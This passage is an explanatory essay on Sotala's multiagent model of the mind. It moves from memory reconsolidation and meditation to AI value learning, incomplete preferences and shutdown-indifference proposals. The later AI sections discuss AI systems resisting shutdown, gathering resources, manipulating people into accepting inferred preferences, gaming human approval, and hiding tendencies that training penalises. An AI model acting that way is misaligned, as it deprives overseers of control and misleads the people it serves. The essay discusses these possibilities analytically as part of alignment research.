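- The effect appears in later tests but not immediately, because the old memory keeps working until the brain fails to store it again.

A study by Kroes and colleagues (2014), which Elsey and colleagues review, comes close to this pattern. Depressed patients learned two stories a week before electroconvulsive therapy and were reminded of one about four minutes before the shock. Patients tested a day later remembered that story worse than the other, while those tested within about two hours remembered both equally well. But Elsey and colleagues warn that a study can meet all four criteria without proving reconsolidation, since the memory might be intact but harder to retrieve.

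Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten (2022), in *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation*, point out that only two of the 91 human studies that Elsey's team assessed tested all the criteria. They also list many failed replications. They think the theory is now almost impossible to refute because its supporters have proposed so many loosely defined conditions for unlocking a memory that they can explain nearly any result.

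### Can talking trigger it?

Richard received neither a drug nor a shock, so the experiments most relevant to his case are those that use only new learning, and they have a poor record. Discover's *Does Memory Reconsolidation Exist?* reports that Tom Hardwicke and colleagues could not replicate a much-cited 2003 study by Walker and colleagues, in which learning a new skill just after recalling an old one had disrupted the old one. In *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning* (2017), van Schie, van Veen and colleagues had 96 people memorise pictures and, a week later, recall them, learn new ones, or do both. They failed to replicate an earlier finding that doing both changes the original memory.

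Another method, retrieval-extinction, looks more like therapy. Researchers remind people of a learned fear, wait a little, and then show them the feared cue repeatedly with no shock. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 studies of how learned fears return, and notes that drug-free treatments have been slow to reach clinical trials despite promising laboratory results. Even where retrieval-extinction works, the cause may not be reconsolidation. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (December 2025) reports three experiments in which the method reduced fear soon after training, an effect that depended on the reminder. But this early effect also depended on the prefrontal cortex and differed from the later reduction in fear in how specific it was to the cue,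 so the two probably have different causes.

Ecker's reply to negative results is that recall alone doesn't unlock a memory. The person also has to experience something that contradicts what the memory leads them to expect, as the pleased faces did for Richard, so an experiment that reminds people of a fear without surprising them *should* fail. The idea has some experimental support, but one of the laboratories behind it has had trouble repeating its own result. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) gave people one surprise, several or none during recall, followed by propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline. One surprise was supposed to be the right amount, but the drug had no effect in that group. Other problems with the data make this failure hard to interpret. Unless researchers can say in advance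 how much surprise a memory needs, they can explain any failed experiment by saying there was no mismatch.

### Does it explain why therapies work?

Lane, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy*, make a claim as broad as Ecker's. They propose that behavioural, cognitive behavioural, emotion-focused and psychodynamic therapy all work by reactivating old memories and building new emotional experiences into them, which the patient then reinforces by practising new behaviour. Patihis (2015), in *Let's be skeptical about reconsolidation and emotional arousal in therapy*, doubts that emotional arousal causes improvement and that therapists can apply the laboratory findings. He points out that earlier therapies built on strong emotion or altered memories also began with great optimism.

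The main rival explanation is that therapy creates a second memory that competes with the first. Most researchers explain exposure therapy this way, because fears often return after it, which shouldn't happen if therapy erased the original learning. Long follow-ups could therefore help separate the two theories, but Richard's case includes only a single later session. He also kept going to meetings and reading his cards, so his improvement could have come from weeks of practice rather than a sudden erasure. Practice may well matter, since *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, a 2025 study of spider phobia, found that lasting improvement depended on meeting a spider again soon after the treatment.

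Attempts to use reconsolidation deliberately in patients have had mixed results. *Mapping memory at scale*, a July 2026 review, reports that the drug propranolol looked promising in healthy volunteers but gave inconsistent results in trials for post-traumatic stress disorder. This counts against the drug more than against the method of Richard's therapist, who relied on new experience. Still, nobody has shown that reconsolidation happens in sessions like his. Coherence Therapy, the method used with Richard, is older than its inventors' interest in reconsolidation, according to an Amazon review that one of Sotala's readers passed on. The inventors may therefore have found a useful technique before they had a mechanism to explain it.

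Sotala never fully accepted the book's claims. He told a reader that he had mostly compared it with techniques that already worked for him, and that reconsolidation would explain why they did. His own model assumes much less than the book, requiring only that contradictory beliefs be more likely to change when both are active. That change could happen either because the old memory is erased or because another memory competes with it.

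### Meditation and unblending

Richard needed a therapist to find his schema, but Sotala thinks meditation can train people to notice such schemas themselves. In IFS, a person is "blended" with a part when they take its output for their own view or for plain fact. While Richard was blended with his self-doubt, he thought his idea might be wrong, without noticing that his mind was producing doubt. Unblending means seeing the thought as a thought, which lets a person ask where it came from.

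Sotala draws on *The Mind Illuminated* (2015), a meditation manual by John Yates, a teacher also known as Culadasa, with Matthew Immergut and Jeremy Graves, to explain how people learn this. The meditator tries to follow the breath, but soon a plan or a worry takes over the workspace, and they forget the breath until they notice that they have forgotten. The manual's advice is to enjoy that moment instead of scolding themselves. In Sotala's terms, this rewards whatever did the noticing, so it happens sooner the next time. With practice, the meditator develops what he calls introspective awareness, in which the workspace holds information about what the mind has just been doing. Someone who notices "I'm angry because I think she ignored me" can compare that thought with everything else they know about her. Conflicts that used to go unnoticed become conscious, and the mind can then integrate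 them.

Schwartz says that people who unblend from all their parts find a calm, curious and compassionate "Self" underneath. For Sotala, the Self is the state in which no subagent dominates, so he doesn't have to add another entity to the model. Calm and curiosity fit this reading well, because a mind that isn't reacting to a threat has attention to spare, but it is less obvious why compassion should be there too.

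### No-self, craving and impermanence

In the 2020 posts, Sotala applies the model to what Buddhists call the three characteristics of existence: impermanence, unsatisfactoriness and no-self. Besides *The Mind Illuminated*, he uses Daniel Ingram's *Mastering the Core Teachings of the Buddha*, his own practice, and predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and tries to reduce the errors by revising the prediction or acting to make it come true.

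Most people feel that there is someone behind their eyes who has their experiences and makes their decisions. Sotala thinks the brain constructs this observer, partly from bodily sensations and partly from a running story that credits one agent with everything the person does. The robot's self-narrating subagent produced the same kind of story. A meditator who examines the observer closely finds more sensations and thoughts, and may stop experiencing them as a self. Sotala claims only that this part of people's experience is a model, not that people don't exist.

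Sotala describes craving as roughly a prediction that one will feel good, or won't feel bad, which the brain maintains even when the evidence contradicts it. He attributes suffering to this mismatch. Someone with a headache feels the pain and also insists that it shouldn't be there, and meditation can weaken the insistence even if the pain stays. Sotala thinks people can still act without craving. They might take a painkiller, for instance, because they judge that it would be better to. Craving also involves assuming a self whose feelings need fixing, so it tends to weaken as the sense of self does.

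Impermanence is relevant because predictions make experience seem more solid than the input behind it. An ache feels like one constant thing until the meditator looks closely and finds many brief, changing sensations. It is hard to keep expecting a pleasant feeling to last while watching it change.

This explains why three teachings that sound unrelated might come from the same practice. But calling craving a prediction doesn't show that the brain treats it as one, and Sotala's evidence is mostly meditators' reports. These reports have the same weakness as reports of inner parts, since meditators learn from manuals what to look for.

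Clinical research supports more modest benefits. In 2023 Julieta Galante and colleagues pooled 13 trials of mindfulness courses with 2,371 adults and found that the courses reduced distress by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with no course, a small to moderate effect. This result is weak evidence for or against Sotala's explanation, because such courses usually last about eight weeks and don't aim to dissolve the self.

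Meditation can also have harmful effects. Nicholas Van Dam and colleagues surveyed nearly 900 American meditators for a 2025 study. Almost 60 percent reported at least one side effect from a checklist, and about 9 percent reported trouble functioning as a result. For a 2017 study, Jared Lindahl and colleagues interviewed Western Buddhist meditators about difficult experiences. Some said that losing their sense of self was frightening, and for some the distress lasted long after a retreat.

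## What the model implies for human values and for AI that learns them

The last post in the series is about AI takeover, but the earlier posts contain little about AI. Sotala gives his views on the subject mostly in an earlier paper and a reply to a comment, and other people worked out much of the rest. Most of them were interested in value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from what they do and say. If a person consists of subagents that want different things, it isn't obvious what the system should infer.

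### Sotala's earlier definition of values

Before writing the series, Sotala (2015) argued in *Desiderata for a model of human values* that a value learner needs to know why people value things. For example, American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, so a plane would have trespassed on every property it crossed. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A system that knew only that people wanted ownership to extend upwards couldn't have predicted that they would accept the change, which took little from landowners and made air travel possible.

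He developed the idea in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), a workshop paper he wrote while a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016). The paper rejects the economist's notion of a preference, which is based only on what a person chooses and ignores what goes on inside them. In one experiment it cites, children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would get the tray they *didn't* point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with five, so an observer who went by their choices would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

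Sotala's alternative borrows from reinforcement learning the distinction between reward, which the learner receives now, and the value of a situation, which is the total reward the learner can expect from there on. He proposed that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person was rewarded, and that the good or bad feeling attached to a concept encodes its value. For example, someone assaulted on a street may later feel afraid just thinking about walking there.

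A value learner would first find out what a person finds rewarding, then map their concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible futures. It would judge its own plans the same way, so it couldn't rewrite the person's brain to make them easier to please if their values would condemn that.

Sotala acknowledged in the paper that people's values contradict each other. He suggested that the system could predict how someone would settle a conflict after thinking it over, but the answer might depend on which dilemma they considered first. In that case there may be no single set of values for the system to find. He also suggested that the system could nudge people towards whichever set was easiest to satisfy, provided their existing values allowed this. He conceded that his framework didn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and that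 it needed to be combined with models of separate mental modules. The series, begun three years later, is such a model, though he may not have written it for that purpose.

### Ethics as negotiation

In a comment on the akrasia post, a reader asked what the multiagent model meant for AI alignment. They thought it might be good news, because a collection of simple subagents could be easier to model than one hopelessly convoluted utility function. Sotala replied that he was still working it out and offered some partial thoughts.

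In Sotala's view, people value kinds of experience that they have previously classed as good or bad, rather than states of the physical world as such. They use their knowledge of the world to predict how to get those experiences. For example, someone who values feeling loved may use their social skills to get into situations where they feel that way. Sotala had written in the series' first post that the concepts behind our values shatter "into a thousand shards" of models held by different subagents.

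On this view, ethics supplies principles that all of a person's subagents can broadly accept. When fear or sexual arousal temporarily gives some subagents more votes, these principles stop them from using those votes for something the others will soon want to undo. Ethics plays a similar role between people, where murder is wrong because nearly everyone prefers a society without it. Sotala doubted that ranking whole worlds from better to worse was a useful goal, and compared it to asking whether a hammer is better than a saw. He added that some of his other thoughts partly contradicted these views.

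This plausibly describes how people make moral decisions, but it means that the outcome of a negotiation depends on which subagents have power as well as on which have a good case. If a frightened protector holds most of the votes, the principles that every subagent can live with may be the protector's. An AI system that could shape the future would also have to choose between worlds somehow, even if ranking them is the wrong way to think about everyday decisions.

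Sotala also doubts that people have a clear line between beliefs and values. He cites Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that merely receiving sensory information often rewires what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky once said he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery. Sotala gives two possible explanations. A subagent that values discovery may be blocking one that values happiness, because the pill would strengthen its rival's bids. Or Yudkowsky as a whole may value real discoveries and predict that the pill would make him care less about them. A value learner would need to know which explanation was right, because the refusal looks the same either way but expresses what Yudkowsky as a whole wants, rather than what one subagent wants, only in the second case.

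### What would an AI learn from Eric?

Eric is a harder case. He agrees to every request because he learned as a child that refusing is unsafe. Inverse reinforcement learning, a common method of value learning, infers a reward function that would make sense of a person's behaviour. If it models Eric as a single, fairly rational agent, it will infer that he likes agreeing, and a system meant to help him might then bring him more requests.

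More data on Eric's behaviour wouldn't necessarily fix this. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal the preferences of an agent whose rationality is unknown, even if one favours simple explanations. Eric could constantly agree because he loves saying yes, or because he hates it but is afraid to refuse. The system has to assume something about how his mind works, and Sotala's model is a candidate for that assumption.

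Even with the right model, the system would have to decide what to do about the protector. The protector's aim of keeping Eric from being punished seems worth respecting, though its method isn't. The system would also have to work out how much each subagent counts, and whether to learn Eric's values now or wait until he has resolved the conflict. Four writers give quite different answers.

Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) is a parallel development and not a response to the series. Kulveit starts from predictive processing. If the brain acts partly to make its predictions come true, someone who strongly expects to fail may bring failure about, and a naive learner would conclude that they wanted to fail. He distinguishes several things that "aligned with a person" could mean:

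- The system goes by whatever the person's mind as a whole puts out, such as their approval, without asking questions.
- It also asks questions. Carefully chosen questions can give more power to one subagent than another, so the system could get nearly any answer it liked.
- It models the whole mind, including the process that combines the subagents. If it then imagines a smarter version of the person, some subagents may grow faster than others and upset the balance.
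- It tries to do what the person wants it to do, and has to work out for itself what that means.

None of these is clearly safe, and Kulveit suggests that aligning AI with people who have first resolved their inner conflicts would be safer. *The self-unalignment problem* argues further against relying on the mind's output, because this neglects whatever the mind's internal vote leaves out, and a clever system may learn how the vote works and change it to win more approval. But one commenter on Kulveit's essay thought that aligning AI with a collection of agents wouldn't be too hard, given a fair way to divide the benefits among them.

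Armstrong would have the system learn Eric's values as they are now. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his 2019 research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The agenda starts with "partial preferences", which are comparisons inside a person's mental models that vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor". The system gives each a weight, generalises it to new situations and adds them up into one utility function. Preferences about preferences adjust the weights. Eric's wish to be better at refusing would reduce the weight of his urge to agree, and the system would discount the urge further because it rests on a false belief about danger. Armstrong wants to end up with a utility function because he expects it to stay stable when an agent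 modifies itself, not because he thinks people have one.

This plan handles Eric fairly well in theory, but each step is difficult. One reader, who valued the existence of positive conscious experiences, didn't know how to extend that preference to arbitrary physical systems or how machine learning could do so. Armstrong gave the plan a ten percent chance of success, or somewhat more. He also expected people to reject any machine's account of their true preferences, and thought the AI might then subtly manipulate them into accepting it. Another reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system even less.

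Alexey Turchin, in an essay from the same year, doubted that people have definite values for an AI to learn. He thought values were useful descriptions of people rather than things in their heads, and poor predictors of behavior. In a 1973 experiment, theology students on their way to give a sermon passed a man lying in their path. About 10 percent of those in a hurry helped him, compared with 63 percent of those with time to spare. But Sotala's model also predicts that a deadline can shift the balance between subagents, so a student who walked past may still have cared about the man. More worryingly, Turchin argued that values often keep each other in check. Someone may want both to consume more and to leave a smaller ecological footprint, and an AI that pursued either wish alone would produce a terrible outcome. He recommended more attention to safety methods that don't depend on human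 values, such as limiting what AI systems can do.

Turchin's essay lists Sotala's series among its reading on subpersonalities. moridinamael's *Mental subagent implications for AI Safety* (2021) doesn't mention Sotala, although Sotala's series had discussed an earlier toy model by moridinamael. moridinamael assumes that subagents are real and asks which of them an AI should ignore. To score a subagent, moridinamael proposes asking all the others how they would feel if it got its way, then adding up the answers, perhaps weighted by how much suffering would result. The AI could ignore a subagent with a very low score.

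Eric's protector would probably do badly on this test, since most of him suffers when it succeeds. But moridinamael points out that sex, ambition and the wish for status might also do badly, and few people want an AI to remove those. The AI also shouldn't remove every belief that wouldn't survive learning the truth, because a person's sense of meaning might be one of them. The essay settles on having the AI "do therapy", guiding people towards realisations they would endorse both before and after having them, without simply telling them what it knows.

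Waiting for integration seems right for Eric, because otherwise the system would preserve a frightened child's rule for the rest of his life. But different routes to integration may lead to different values, and a system that guides him will be choosing between them. Kulveit's version avoids this by having people resolve their internal conflicts first, but that would take a very long time.

### Can a divided mind be rational?

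Decision theorists have a standard argument that an agent without a utility function will waste its resources. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They will pay a little for each swap and end up where they began, with less money. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) argues that an agent can avoid such losses without having one overall utility function.

In this example, two subagents accept a trade only if neither loses and at least one gains. The table gives how much each subagent values each of the three options.

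| Option | First subagent | Second subagent |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| X′ | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 |

The pair will trade X for X′, because the first gains and the second loses nothing. They won't trade either of these for Y, because the first would lose, and they won't trade Y for either, because the second would lose. Economists call such preferences incomplete. This isn't indifference, because if Y were exactly as good as both X and X′, the pair wouldn't prefer X′ to X. No single utility function can represent these preferences. Yet no series of trades can bring the pair back to where they started, because every trade they accept raises the sum of their two values.

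The pair's final state depends on its starting state. Wentworth came to the idea through financial markets, which are hard to exploit. He explained in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) that even ideal markets don't maximise expected utility. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, who never vote to redistribute it. He showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, and guessed that humans behave much like such a committee. In a later review of the post, he cited Sotala's series as evidence that people aren't single utility maximisers.

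The two models differ more than they appear to, because Wentworth's subagents each have a veto, while those in Sotala's robot only have votes in a lottery. Under the lottery, the pair might trade X′ for Y when the second subagent wins, then Y for X when the first does, and then X for X′. Anyone charging a small fee per trade could repeat this cycle until the pair had no money left. That is a defect in a rational agent, but it makes the lottery a better model of someone who keeps joining and quitting the same gym. A commenter suggested a compromise, in which only subagents strong enough to block a given decision count as members of the committee.

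Wentworth's result shows that certain preferences can be described as those of a committee. This would be true even if nothing in the brain corresponded to the committee's members, so the result also can't show that the brain contains subagents. Another commenter pointed out that the result depends entirely on the rule that the committee's decisions must be unanimous.

Wentworth later decided that his main claim was wrong. In a conversation retold in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that a market of utility maximisers would turn into a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), where they explain that subagents that can make binding contracts can do better than ones that can only veto.

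Using the table's values, suppose that half the time the pair holds X and someone offers Y, and half the time it holds Y and someone offers X′. Without a contract, the pair refuses both offers, so it ends with X half the time and Y half the time, and each subagent averages 1.5. If the subagents contract in advance to accept both offers, the pair ends with Y half the time and X′ half the time. The second subagent still averages 1.5, but the first now averages 2. The contract also gives the pair a complete ranking, with X′ above Y and Y above X. If the two offers aren't equally common, the subagents can use a lottery to decide which vetoes to give up, so that neither loses on average.

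The reply seems right about subagents that can foresee offers, agree on how likely they are, and keep their promises. Sotala's subagents are poor at all three. The robot's subagents can't detect one another, and Eric's protectors disagree about what happens to people who refuse. If anything, the reply describes what integration might achieve. The reply also doesn't prove that every agent with incomplete preferences must lose out. Sami Petersen argued later in 2023 that such an agent can avoid doing worse than it needed to if it follows a suitable rule for choosing over time. The correction has spread more slowly than the original post, and in February 2026 a reader was still warning newcomers to that post that Wentworth had changed his mind.

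### AI systems with parts

The dispute matters for AI because of a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An AI that prefers to keep running might resist being switched off, and one that prefers to stop might try to get itself switched off. An AI with complete preferences avoids both problems only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, and any small change breaks the tie. Thornley would therefore train AI to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, just as Wentworth's pair has none between X and Y. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that their argument counted against this plan, because the AI would have a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley has continued to develop the plan, with a further version in September 2025.

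One reader of Wentworth's first post hoped for something simpler, a committee in which one member vetoes any plan to disable the off switch. The reply was that building that member would be as hard as the original problem.

In a 2023 post, Sotala considered whether internal conflict might protect us, because any sufficiently complex mind would be too divided to take over the world in pursuit of one goal. He agreed that conflict is a real problem for complex minds, but noted that people and organisations often act as if they had unified goals anyway. Therapy and meditation can make a person more unified, and a designer could build something similar into a machine. He also thought that much human inconsistency had been socially useful. People who are punished for a trait learn to hide it, but keep the urge to express it when they can get away with it. However, he expected that working out how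 much priority to give each subagent would take trial and error in the real world, and that an AI might pursue poor substitutes for its goals, as people do.

Internal conflict seems a weak safeguard, because subagents that disagree about nearly everything might still agree to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with most goals. Training may also recreate the social pressure that Sotala describes. Developers penalise AI systems for some outputs and can't always tell whether this removes the underlying tendency or only hides it.

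Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, applies a similar picture to people and AI. A shard is a set of computations that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in particular contexts. A baby rewarded by the taste of juice develops a shard that steers it towards juice when juice is around, and an adult has many shards that bid for different plans. This closely resembles Sotala's account of subagents as learned responses. He had also used the word "shards" three years earlier, though that doesn't show that Pope and Turner drew on his work.

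A small experiment gives the theory some support. Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a neural network trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found eleven channels that tracked the cheese, and could redirect the network by editing them. One trained system can evidently have several goals that depend on context. Nothing in the experiment suggests that these goals had their own beliefs or bargained with each other, as subagents do in Sotala's model.

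More recently, researchers have looked for mathematics that would cover people, their parts and the groups they belong to. Kulveit's research group studies systems made up of humans and AIs, according to AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). In November 2024, Kulveit called for a formal account of "hierarchical agency". Game theory describes how agents deal with their equals, but not how an agent relates to the agents inside it. In 2025 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent at any scale is a coalition of smaller ones. Simply adding up the members' utilities would reward any member that exaggerated how much it cared, so Ngo looks for decision procedures that give members reason to be honest. A commenter linked Ngo's post to Kulveit's 2018 essay, but the post's connection to Sotala's series is a similarity of ideas.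 Exaggeration is also a problem for Sotala's robot, since a protector that sounds the alarm loudly enough can win even when there is no danger.
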